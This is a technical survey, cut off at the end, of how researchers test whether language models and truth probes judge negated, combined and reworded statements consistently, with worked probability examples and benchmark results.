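# Logical Consistency Under Negation and Composition as a Test of What Language Models Represent

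## Statements, truth values and what a probe reads

A language model is a computer program that predicts what text comes next from the text it has received. Researchers who want to know what a model represents about the world often test whether its verdicts are logically consistent. They ask it to judge a statement and its negation, two statements joined by "and" or "or", or one statement in several wordings. They also run this test on the verdicts of a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the model to tell true statements from false ones.

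Adding "not" to the true sentence "Paris is in France" makes it false. "France contains Paris" shares only two words with the original but is still true. A system that compares sentences by their words will place the original closer to its negation than to "France contains Paris", while a system that compares them by meaning will do the reverse.

The mismatch is easy to quantify. Divide the number of distinct words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in both together. "Paris is in France" and its negation score 4/5, or 0.8, while "Paris is in France" and "France contains Paris" score 2/5, or 0.4. This is how people normally write: to negate a sentence they add a word and keep the rest, and to reword it they replace most of what was there. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the effect in a small collection of instructions and hypotheses. Reversals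 had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original text, and faithful rewrites about 0.06. A test that uses only natural examples therefore mixes up meaning and wording. The remedy is to fill all four cells of a two-by-two design, which for Paris could look like this:

| Compared with "Paris is in France" | Word overlap 0.8 | Word overlap 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Paris is located in France" | "France contains Paris" |
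| Opposite meaning | "Paris is not in France" | "France excludes Paris" |

The number of shared words is constant within each column, so a system that separates the two rows must be using something else.

### Sentences, propositions and likely text

A sentence is a string of words, and a proposition is what it states. Different sentences can state the same proposition, as "Paris is in France" and the German "Paris liegt in Frankreich" do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that different people can believe in common and that are true or false in the first place. One sentence can also state different propositions. If Smith in London and Ramirez in Madrid both think "it is raining", and it is raining only in London, then Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they believe different propositions. Philosophers disagree about whether propositions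 exist as separate entities. The tests need only the weaker claim that sentences can agree or disagree in what they state.

A truth value is either "true" or "false", so it carries much less information than a proposition. "Paris is in France" and "Seven is a prime number" have the same truth value but express different propositions. A model could track truth values well and still confuse one true statement with another.

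Four things are easy to run together here:

- **What is true.** Geography settles this, whatever the model does.
- **What the model represents as true.** This is a matter of its internal state, if that state distinguishes true statements from false ones at all.
- **What the model says.** This is its output, for example the word "False" in reply to a question about "Paris is not in France".
- **What is likely to appear in text.** This is the probability the model gives to the statement itself, as a piece of writing.

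*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) showed that the text a model rates as likely can differ greatly from text that is true. When LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from 2023, was given the words "The city of Paris is not in", it rated "France" as the most probable country to come next, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for a set of plain statements about cities, but −0.63 for the negated versions. Using high probability as a sign of what the model represents as true would therefore give the wrong answer for most of the negated statements.

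### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in every layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token that could come next. For example, after "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the process.

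The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant using example dialogues and ratings of its answers.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations over "Paris" are identical in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The model cannot combine all the words until the end of the sentence, so that is where to look for a truth value. Marks and Tegmark tested this on LLaMA-2-13B with two prompts. In one, the model had to judge whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. The other replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into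 the Chicago run, one token position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying affected the answer at three places: the city name, the end of the statement with its full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The activations at the end of the statement looked like the best candidates for a stored truth value, so Marks and Tegmark took their readings there.

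### Directions and probes

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a probe works. Suppose two true statements have the activations (3, 1) and (4, 3), and two false ones have (0, 1) and (1, 3). The true statements average (3.5, 2) and the false ones (0.5, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 0), a direction in activation space that separates the true statements from the false ones. The second number, which perhaps varies with sentence length, is 1 or 3 in both groups, so it does not help distinguish them.

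We score a statement by multiplying its activation by the direction, number by number, and adding up the results. The true statements score 9 and 12 and the false ones 0 and 3, so a threshold of 6 sorts all four correctly. A classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold is called a linear probe. In general the score is w · h + b, where h is the activation, w holds the weights and b shifts the threshold. We can find w by subtracting averages or by using logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b until the examples marked "true" get high probabilities and those marked "false" get low ones.

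Both methods are supervised because they need statements labeled "true" or "false". An unsupervised method instead relies on some structure in the data. The best-known example for truth is contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe whose outputs for a statement and its negation are confident and opposite.

If a probe also separates true from false statements that it was not trained on, then the activations contain something that correlates with truth in those statements, though it may not be truth itself. In the toy example, the direction might equally well track whether a statement sounds familiar, if the true examples happened to be the familiar ones. A working probe also does not show that the model uses the information when it produces an answer.

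### Scoring with AUROC

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often written AUC. It is the fraction of all pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true statement has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, regardless of how many true and false statements the set contains.

As an example, suppose a scorer ignores the word "not" and measures only how strongly two place names go together, apart from a little noise:

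| Statement | Truth value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | true | 0.9 |
| "Paris is not in France" | false | 0.8 |
| "Paris is in Japan" | false | 0.2 |
| "Paris is not in Japan" | true | 0.1 |

Pairing each true statement with each false one gives four pairs. "Paris is in France" scores higher than both false statements and "Paris is not in Japan" scores lower than both, so the AUROC is 2/4, or 0.5. The AUROC is 1 on the two plain statements alone and 0 on the two negated ones. An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1, because reversing the scores would put every pair in the right order. Values well below 0.5 mean that the scores are systematically reversed, not that they are unrelated to truth.

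### Surface-level and concept-level representation

A surface-level representation varies with the words of a text, their order or their number, whereas a concept-level representation varies with the text's meaning. The distinction is a matter of degree, and the evidence on where current systems stand depends heavily on which examples a study compares.

Much of that evidence concerns sentence embeddings, in which a model represents each sentence as one vector and the similarity of two sentences is measured by the similarity of their vectors. Frias tested nine configurations of such models on two tasks. When reversals that kept the wording were compared with rewrites that changed it, 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task had an AUROC of exactly 0, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar to its original than any rewrite did. When word overlap was balanced, as in the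 two-by-two design, the same nine configurations had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.815. Each cell held only ten pairs per task, so the individual figures are rough. But the models were the same in both comparisons, so the choice of examples alone made them look inverted.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, controlled for wording in another way. They inserted a single word, either "not" or an article such as "the", which should leave the meaning unchanged. For a Dutch model on short descriptions of job skills, "not" moved the vector clearly further than an article did, and the two distributions of similarity hardly overlapped (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1). For fastText, an older method, "not" moved the vector less than an article did. They inserted the words at random positions, which made many of the sentences ungrammatical and may explain some of the movement.

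Word order is a harder test. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" share every word but state different things. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, used English sentence pairs roughly like these, with word overlap matched between paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Simple comparisons of separately computed vectors from purpose-built embedding models mostly gave an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65, barely above guessing. Deng then had language models process both sentences of a pair together and trained a linear probe on the last activation. For models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters from three families, this probe reached about 0.90 to 0.96. It fell to chance when a random sentence replaced the second one, so it was responding to the relation between the two sentences. These models could therefore determine whether two sentences meant the same thing when they processed both together.

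The degree to which a large model's activations reflect wording or meaning varies by layer. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 using paraphrases such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They tested whether sentences that are neighbours in activation space have paraphrases that are also neighbours. The match was poor in the early layers and good in the central ones. They also averaged the activations of each sentence's translations into six languages, which share its meaning but few of its words. Removing the direction of this average from the sentence and its paraphrase sharply changed how well the two matched, so at least part of the meaning lies along a direction that a linear method can find. However, shared subject matter probably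 improves the match, so a layer could score well without distinguishing "Paris is in France" from "Paris is not in France".

### Why read truth from inside a model

The practical reason to probe a model's activations is that its outputs are an unreliable guide to what it has learned. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, traced this problem to training. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common human errors, and one trained to produce answers people rate highly may output falsehoods that the raters fail to notice. Either model may still hold the correct information, since keeping track of what is true helps with many tasks, including predicting text. If so, a probe could reveal errors that human judges would miss. Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' claim that a program which only predicts the next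 word can't know anything. They argue that it confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about some things.

There is fairly direct evidence that models can hold information their answers don't show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, which is close to an AUROC computed question by question. A linear probe on the activations ranked the answers better than any score they took from the models' output probabilities. The relative gap averaged 40%, and ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked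 the correct answer first although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Some of the gap may be due to training, since the probe learned from labelled examples and the output scores didn't.

Negation can produce a starker gap between a model's answers and what a probe reads from its activations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true or false, and compared their answers with linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt. For the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, the probes separated true from false perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The models' own preference for "True" over "False", converted to AUROC, scored only about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27 for Apertus, which means Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones. Fine-tuning on example dialogues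 brought both models' answers close to the level of the probes or up to it. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 had no such gap, because their answers already ranked all or nearly all of the negated statements correctly.

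## The logical conditions and how a test is built from them

A valuation assigns "true" or "false" to every statement in a set. Two statements A and B have four possible valuations: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Each valuation also determines the truth value of "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". A system's yes/no verdicts are consistent if they match one of the four. A system that accepts A, accepts B and rejects "A and B" is inconsistent, because its verdicts match none of them.

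A system that gives probabilities can spread its confidence over the four possibilities. Let w₁ be the weight on "both", w₂ on "only A", w₃ on "only B" and w₄ on "neither", with no weight below 0 and a total of 1. Then P(A), the probability of A, is w₁ + w₂, and P(B) is w₁ + w₃. The probabilities are coherent if some set of weights produces all of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) points out, a valuation is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. All the following conditions come from this picture:

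| Condition | Yes/no verdicts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | "Not A" has the opposite verdict to A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Double negation | "Not not A" has the same verdict as A | P(not not A) = P(A) |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are | max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| Disjunction | "A or B" is true exactly when at least one part is | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) |
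| De Morgan's laws | "Not (A and B)" matches "not A or not B"; "not (A or B)" matches "not A and not B" | The same pairs have equal probabilities |
| Equivalence | Equivalent statements have the same verdict | If A and B are equivalent, P(A) = P(B) |
| Entailment | If A entails B and A is true, B is true | If A entails B, P(A) ≤ P(B) |

The disjunction rule subtracts P(A and B) because P(A) + P(B) counts w₁ twice. The upper limit on P(A and B) holds because w₁ is part of both P(A) and P(B). The lower limit holds because P(A) + P(B) − 1 equals w₁ − w₄, which can't be more than w₁.

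### Why P(A) and P(B) do not fix P(A and B)

Let A be "this fair coin lands heads", so P(A) is 0.5. If B is "it lands tails", P(A and B) is 0. If B is "it does not land tails", P(A and B) is 0.5. If B is "a second coin lands heads", P(A and B) is 0.25. P(B) is 0.5 in all three cases, so P(A) and P(B) alone do not determine P(A and B). A tester who multiplies them to get the "correct" answer assumes that A and B are independent. Without that assumption, the test can only check whether P(A and B) lies within its limits, which here are 0 and 0.5. When P(A) and P(B) are each 0 or 1, the two limits are equal, which is why the rule for verdicts is simpler.

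So turning probabilities into verdicts can also create contradictions. Suppose A and B are independent statements, each with a probability of 0.6. Their conjunction then has a probability of 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts A and accepts B but rejects "A and B", although its probabilities are coherent. More statements make this worse, since ten statements can each have a probability of 0.9 while their conjunction has a probability of 0. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) accordingly counts the step from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B" as a fallacy that models should reject.

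The complement condition has no such problem, because if A is above 0.5 then "not A" is below it. Entailment also avoids the problem with one premise, but not with two. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used items such as "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird", which together entail "Blackbirds have wings". A model that gives each premise a probability of 0.7 can coherently give the conclusion 0.4, but a yes/no test would record a contradiction.

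### A worked example

Let A be "It will rain in Paris tomorrow" and B be "It will be windy in Paris tomorrow". Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.70 to A, 0.40 to "not A", 0.60 to B, 0.65 to "A and B", and 0.80 to "A or B".

| Condition | Calculation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 instead of 1 | 0.10 |
| Lower limit on "A and B" | 0.70 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.30, and 0.65 is above it | 0 |
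| Upper limit on "A and B" | min(0.70, 0.60) = 0.60, and 0.65 is above it | 0.05 |
| Disjunction | 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.65 = 0.65 instead of 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "A and B" entails A | 0.65 ≤ 0.70 | 0 |
| "A and B" entails B | 0.65 > 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A entails "A or B" | 0.70 ≤ 0.80 | 0 |
| B entails "A or B" | 0.60 ≤ 0.80 | 0 |

The two violations of 0.05 are the same error counted twice. Lowering "A and B" to 0.50 would remove every violation except the first, but so would raising B to 0.75. The test therefore detects an inconsistency but doesn't identify which answer is wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts everything except "not A". These answers fit the valuation in which A and B are both true, so a yes/no test would detect no violation.

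Checking conditions one at a time can also miss an incoherence. If a system gives each of three candidates for one office a 0.5 probability of winning, any two of these probabilities are compatible, but the three add up to 1.5. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) addresses this with de Finetti's coherence theorem, in which each probability is the price at which the system would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The probabilities are incoherent exactly when a trader can combine bets to guarantee a profit. Here the trader sells the system all three tickets for 1.50 and pays out at most 1. The largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake measures how incoherent the whole set is, and it can be computed with linear programming, a standard optimization method.

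### Measures of inconsistency

The simplest measure is the mean absolute violation of the complement condition, the average of |P(A) + P(not A) − 1| over all pairs. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used it as the main measure and also reported the signed average. The pairs (0.70, 0.40) and (0.50, 0.40) have violations of +0.10 and −0.10, so the absolute average is 0.10 and the signed average is 0. A signed average far from 0 indicates a general lean towards "yes" or "no". For pairs where A entails B, the paper averaged the amount by which P(A) exceeds P(B), counting 0 where it doesn't.

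They also counted the share of pairs in which both probabilities fall on the same side of 0.5. For these pairs, a program that accepts statements above 0.5 and rejects those below it would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. The two measures can rank pairs differently. The pair (0.55, 0.52) has a violation of only 0.07, but the program accepts both statements, whereas (0.95, 0.30) has a violation of 0.25, but the program accepts one and rejects the other.

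Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, object that linear measures treat (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) as equally bad. Both are off by 0.10, but in the second pair the system calls "not A" a 1-in-100 chance when its answer to A implies about 1 in 9. Their alternative is the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker who prices bets logarithmically. With p for P(A) and q for P(not A), it is

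−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. They count a check as failed at 0.01 or above, so the rain example, at 0.011, just fails.

A stricter measure scores a whole family of statements together. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) defines a family as a base question and four reformulations, and counts it as consistent only if the model answers all five correctly. The score therefore mixes consistency with accuracy, since a model that gives five consistent but wrong answers also fails. It is also bound to be lower than accuracy on single questions. If a model had a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 77% of the time. A version without answer labels would instead check whether any valuation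 fits all five answers.

Noise is expected to cause some violation, because a system may give slightly different probabilities when it receives the same question twice. Li and colleagues repeated the questions to Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, and estimated that noise alone would produce a violation of 0.013. The actual violation was 0.064. The effect of rewording is harder to rule out. They expressed the negation of a label in two ways, "not X" and "either Y or Z", and Jev's answers to these differed by 0.060 on average. Part of the apparent failure on negation may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording, which a good test would measure with paraphrases that contain no negation.

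### Why consistency needs accuracy and confidence beside it

A system that answers 0.5 to everything has a complement violation of 0. It also satisfies every other condition in the first table, because 0.5 lies within the limits for "A and B", and the rule for "A or B" gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A test needs something more to catch it, such as the three candidates above or the statement "A or not A", which must have a probability of 1. A system that places Paris in Japan and answers every related question accordingly is both consistent and confident, so only a comparison with the facts will expose the error.

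Test reports should therefore give accuracy and confidence, for example the average distance from 0.5, together with any measure of consistency. A more confident system can also look more coherent than a less confident one, because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave little room for a violation as long as they point in the right directions. Li and colleagues checked for this by repeating their comparison on pairs where both systems assigned similar probabilities to statement A.

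Accuracy can also mislead if a model is biased toward one answer. Hasan and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and questions whose correct answer is "No", then report the lower of the two. A model that always answers "Yes" scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. One small model they tested had an overall accuracy of 55% but scored only 0.095 on this measure, because it nearly always answered "Yes".

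A test that scores only some of its items can also miss problems. Ward and colleagues count an entailment item only if the model accepts both premises, which is reasonable because a model that rejects a premise has no reason to accept the conclusion. But a model that rejects everything then has no items scored, so the score should be reported with the number of items counted.

### Writing a negation that reverses the truth value

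The complement condition applies only to contradictories, two statements of which exactly one must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) distinguishes them from contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. "The soup is hot" and "The soup is not hot" are contradictories, while "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" are contraries, because the soup could be lukewarm. A system can therefore give "hot" and "cold" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 without error. A total above 1 is an error even for contraries, as when a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election.

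Adding "not" to a sentence doesn't always produce its contradictory. People often take "not happy" to mean "rather unhappy", although "not sad" doesn't normally suggest "rather happy". "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it won't rain", rather than that the speaker has no opinion. A model that follows normal usage could reject both "Chris is happy" and "Chris is not happy" if Chris's mood is average. This problem is much less likely with statements about where a city is.

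With "all" and "some", inserting "not" next to the verb gives the wrong statement, or an ambiguous one:

| Original | With "not" at the verb | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| "All the boys left" | "All the boys didn't leave" (none left, or not all did) | "Not all the boys left" |
| "Some birds fly" | "Some birds do not fly" (both can be true) | "No birds fly" |
| "The children are asleep" | "The children are not asleep" (usually: none is) | "At least one child is not asleep" |

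Negating a conjunction causes a similar problem, which matters for De Morgan's laws. "Ann and Ben are not at home" normally means that both are out, while the negation of "Ann and Ben are at home" is also true if only one of them is out. Writing "It is not the case that both are at home" is clumsy but avoids this ambiguity. Word order can also change what "not" or "no" applies to. "With no job will I be happy" means every job would make me unhappy, while "With no job I will be happy" means I'd be happy without one. *This is not a Dataset* (2023), a large negation benchmark, therefore distinguishes negating a whole clause from negating part of it.

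Negating prefixes have to be checked word by word because they are not always equivalent to "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) sorts negation into types that include "not", prefixes such as "un-" and "im-", words like "refuse", and antonyms. When generating test texts, Petcu and colleagues treated prefixes as always equivalent to "not". The equivalence holds for "impossible" and "not possible", but "unhappy" is a contrary of "happy", so "not unhappy" is weaker than "happy". A double-negation test that requires equal probabilities for the two would penalize a correct answer.

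Some statements have no clear truth value for negation to reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people often agreed that a borderline case is neither tall nor not tall, and some were willing to say that it is both. A false presupposition has a similar effect. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. The philosophers Gottlob Frege and Peter Strawson held that neither this sentence nor "The king of France is not bald" is true. Bertrand Russell held that the second sentence is ambiguous. It is false if it means that France has a king who isn't bald, and true if it means only that France has no bald king. A model that rejects both sentences may therefore still have understood them.

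One remedy is to leave such statements out, and another is to allow a third value. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate probabilities for True, False and Neither. Suppose "He is tall", said of a man of average height, gets 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The probabilities of "tall" and "not tall" add up to 0.7, but this is not a contradiction because the remaining 0.3 is on "Neither". Gu and Chen offer "Cannot be determined" as a third answer, and this answer should stay the same when a question is negated.

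Whether something can be determined may in turn depend on what "not" means. In many databases and logic programs, "not A" holds whenever A can't be derived from the available facts and rules. If a timetable lists no five o'clock train, then under this meaning there isn't one, whereas in classical logic the timetable alone doesn't settle whether there is one. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can follow whichever meaning the prompt specifies. An ordinary consistency test is safest when it uses statements for which the different meanings of "not" give the same result.

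Because negations can go wrong in many ways, test builders check them before using them. Paleka and colleagues used a second model call to reject pairs in which one question wasn't the negation of the other. Gu and Chen inspected theirs by hand but didn't measure how well inspectors agreed. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses fixed rewriting rules, automatic checks, and review by both models and people.

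### Whether answering "No" negates a statement

Many tests compare the answers "Yes" and "No" to a question instead of negating a statement. Contrast-consistent search can use either kind of contrast pair: "Is grass green? Yes" and "Is grass green? No", or "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes both kinds as the assertion and denial of one proposition, which is correct for a plain question with a clear answer. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes the pairs more loosely, as a question followed by one of two mutually exclusive answers. But two mutually exclusive answers can both be wrong, as "Paris" and "Rome" are for the capital of Spain, so these would be contraries.

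Negative questions break the equivalence. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "Yes" or "No". "Yes" affirms the positive statement ("I agree") under one convention and the negative one ("I do not agree") under the other, which the Japanese "hai" follows. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models on short moral stories in six languages, with each reply opening with "yes" or "no" and continuing with a full sentence. The paper interpreted the opening word by the first convention and compared it with the sentence that followed. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". The full sentences closely matched the models' free-form answers, so the judgments had hardly changed. A test that used only the first word would have recorded many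 false contradictions.

Some existing tests run this risk. In one of Gu and Chen's families, the premises establish that the ground is wet and the question is "Is the ground not wet?". The expected answer is "No", so a model that answers "Yes", meaning "Yes, it is wet", gets no credit. Negative questions can also sound like requests for agreement. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with versions using "not correct" and "not valid", which have the same right answers. Across 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 33.6% with the "not" versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "Yes" to 23.5% of the "incorrect" and "invalid" questions and 84.5% of the "not" versions, as one would expect if it took "Is it not correct that…?" as an invitation to agree.

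Answering habits affect answers to plain questions too. Huang and colleagues asked about each story in opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right", and measured a preference for "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. The preference averaged 0.11 on their scale, which means the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions add up to about 0.78 instead of 1. The complement condition would count that as incoherence even if the model's evaluation of the story never changed.

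*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes incoherent answers either to incoherent beliefs or to a method of reading out beliefs that distorts them. Answers given in separate conversations should still be coherent, since they concern the same facts. But changing the method can change the result. When Li and colleagues read the probability of "yes" from the first token of Qwen3.8-27B's answer, P(A) and P(not A) added up to less than 1 on average. When they asked the same model to write its probabilities down, the totals were slightly more than 1.

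They reduced the ambiguity of negative questions by asking "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?". They also renamed one set of labels, "yes", "no" and "maybe", to avoid asking whether the label was "not no". Labels that express falsity, such as "contradiction", still turned into double negatives, so they repeated the comparison without those labels.

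## How consistently models judge negated, combined and reworded statements

Early language models often judged a sentence the same way whether or not it contained "not". Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, showed models two sentences at a time and asked whether the first makes the second true, false or neither. For example, "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had" makes "Some people have not had the opportunities you have had" true. Models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters mostly did no better than guessing. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on this task, and did worse on fill-in-the-blank tasks.

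Training made more difference than size. On one set of sentences, where guessing scores 33%, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 27% and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, scored 64%. Truong and colleagues point out that the instruction training may have included similar tasks. InstructGPT still did slightly worse than guessing on items such as whether "The man does not own a dog" entails "The man does not own a mammal". It doesn't, because he may own a cat. Owning a dog does entail owning a mammal, and the model seemed to apply this rule to the negated sentence too.

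*This is not a Dataset* tested models on 381,300 true and false sentences generated from WordNet, a database of relations between words. The percentages below are the share of correct verdicts on all sentences of each kind:

| Example | Truth value | LLaMA-65B | Flan-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bills are commonly part of birds" | true | 96.3% | 86.1% |
| "Bills are never part of birds" | false | 3.1% | 96.1% |
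| "Bills are commonly part of human bodies" | false | 1.3% | 94.6% |
| "Bills are never part of human bodies" | true | 99.3% | 6.2% |

LLaMA-65B, a base model, answered "True" to nearly everything. Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, judged the plain sentences well but answered "False" to nearly every negated one. Two native speakers agreed with only about 90% of the labels in a sample of 220 sentences, but label errors can't explain a score as low as 6.2%.

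A year later, Ward and colleagues tested whether models that accept two premises also accept the conclusion. They found no clear trend across OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models, although the most accurate one, Claude Instant 1.2, was also the most coherent.

Models now handle a single "not" much better than they used to. When Gu and Chen negated 350 questions in April 2026, the models correctly reversed their answers in 92 to 99% of cases. Open questions are still difficult. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often gave the same answer to a question and its negated version.

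### One question in five wordings

Gu and Chen's benchmark has 350 families of five questions each, divided equally among seven kinds of reasoning. Single and double negation apply to every family, the passive voice to 300, contraposition to 290, quantifier rewriting to 60 and De Morgan's laws to 50. Contraposition turns "If it is raining, the ground is wet" into "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Quantifier rewriting replaces a statement about "all" or "some" with an equivalent one, such as "All cats are mammals" with "There is no cat that is not a mammal". The passive voice serves as a control because it changes the wording without adding any logic.

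They tested five models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning before the answer. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contra-position | Double negation | Single negation | Quantifier rewriting | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 90.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 98.0 |
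| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 91.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 83.1 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 90.0 | 99.7 |

De Morgan's laws caused almost no trouble: every model scored 100% except Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 96%.

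GPT-5.4-mini has an accuracy of 98.9% but a consistency of 60.3%. Accuracy covers only the base questions, which are the easiest, while consistency requires correct answers to all five questions in a family. The other columns imply about 80 errors under contraposition, 54 under double negation, 19 under single negation and 10 elsewhere. Adding the 4 errors on base questions gives about 167 errors in 1,750 answers, or an accuracy of roughly 90%. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would answer all five questions correctly in about 60% of families. Rewording therefore lowers accuracy from 99% to 90%, and requiring five correct answers lowers the score from 90% to 60%.

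Errors can also cluster, as they did with GPT-5.4. It failed on 47 families without extended reasoning and on 47 mostly different families with it. Reasoning cut the failures on nested negation, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", from 25 families to 3, but raised the failures on "all" and "some" from 4 families to 40. In those 40 families the model gave 119 wrong answers, all of them "Cannot be determined". Family consistency stayed at 86.6% because the number of failed families was the same, and a family with one error counts the same as a family with five.

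Gu and Chen call these abstentions excessively cautious. Some might be defensible if the items include inferences from "all" to "some", because in modern logic "All unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, while "Some unicorns are white" is false.

The figures for individual transformations seem to measure how often a model's answer agrees with its own base answer, whether right or wrong. Gu and Chen define them as the share of families in which the model answers both the base question and its reformulation correctly. Double negation applies to every family, so under that definition a model's score on it could not exceed its share of correct base answers. But GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scores 95.4% on double negation and answers only 92.9% of the base questions correctly. The choice of definition hardly matters for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, which got nearly all the base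 questions right, but measuring agreement hides many of the abstentions above.

Contraposition also makes the inference harder. Given "If it is raining, the ground is wet" and "It is raining", a model can conclude in one step that the ground is wet. With the contraposed version, "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining", the model has to suppose that the ground is dry and notice that this contradicts the rain. A model could therefore recognize that the two conditionals are equivalent and still make more mistakes with the second. This would fit GPT-5.4-mini's large improvement with high reasoning, which raised its contraposition score from 72.4% to 94.5%. Instructing it to think step by step raised its family consistency by only 1.4 points, well within the margin of error.

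### When "not" sounds like a request for agreement

People often hear negative questions as requests for agreement, so some of the apparent contradictions may come from a reasonable reading of the question. Hasan and colleagues provide the best data for checking this.

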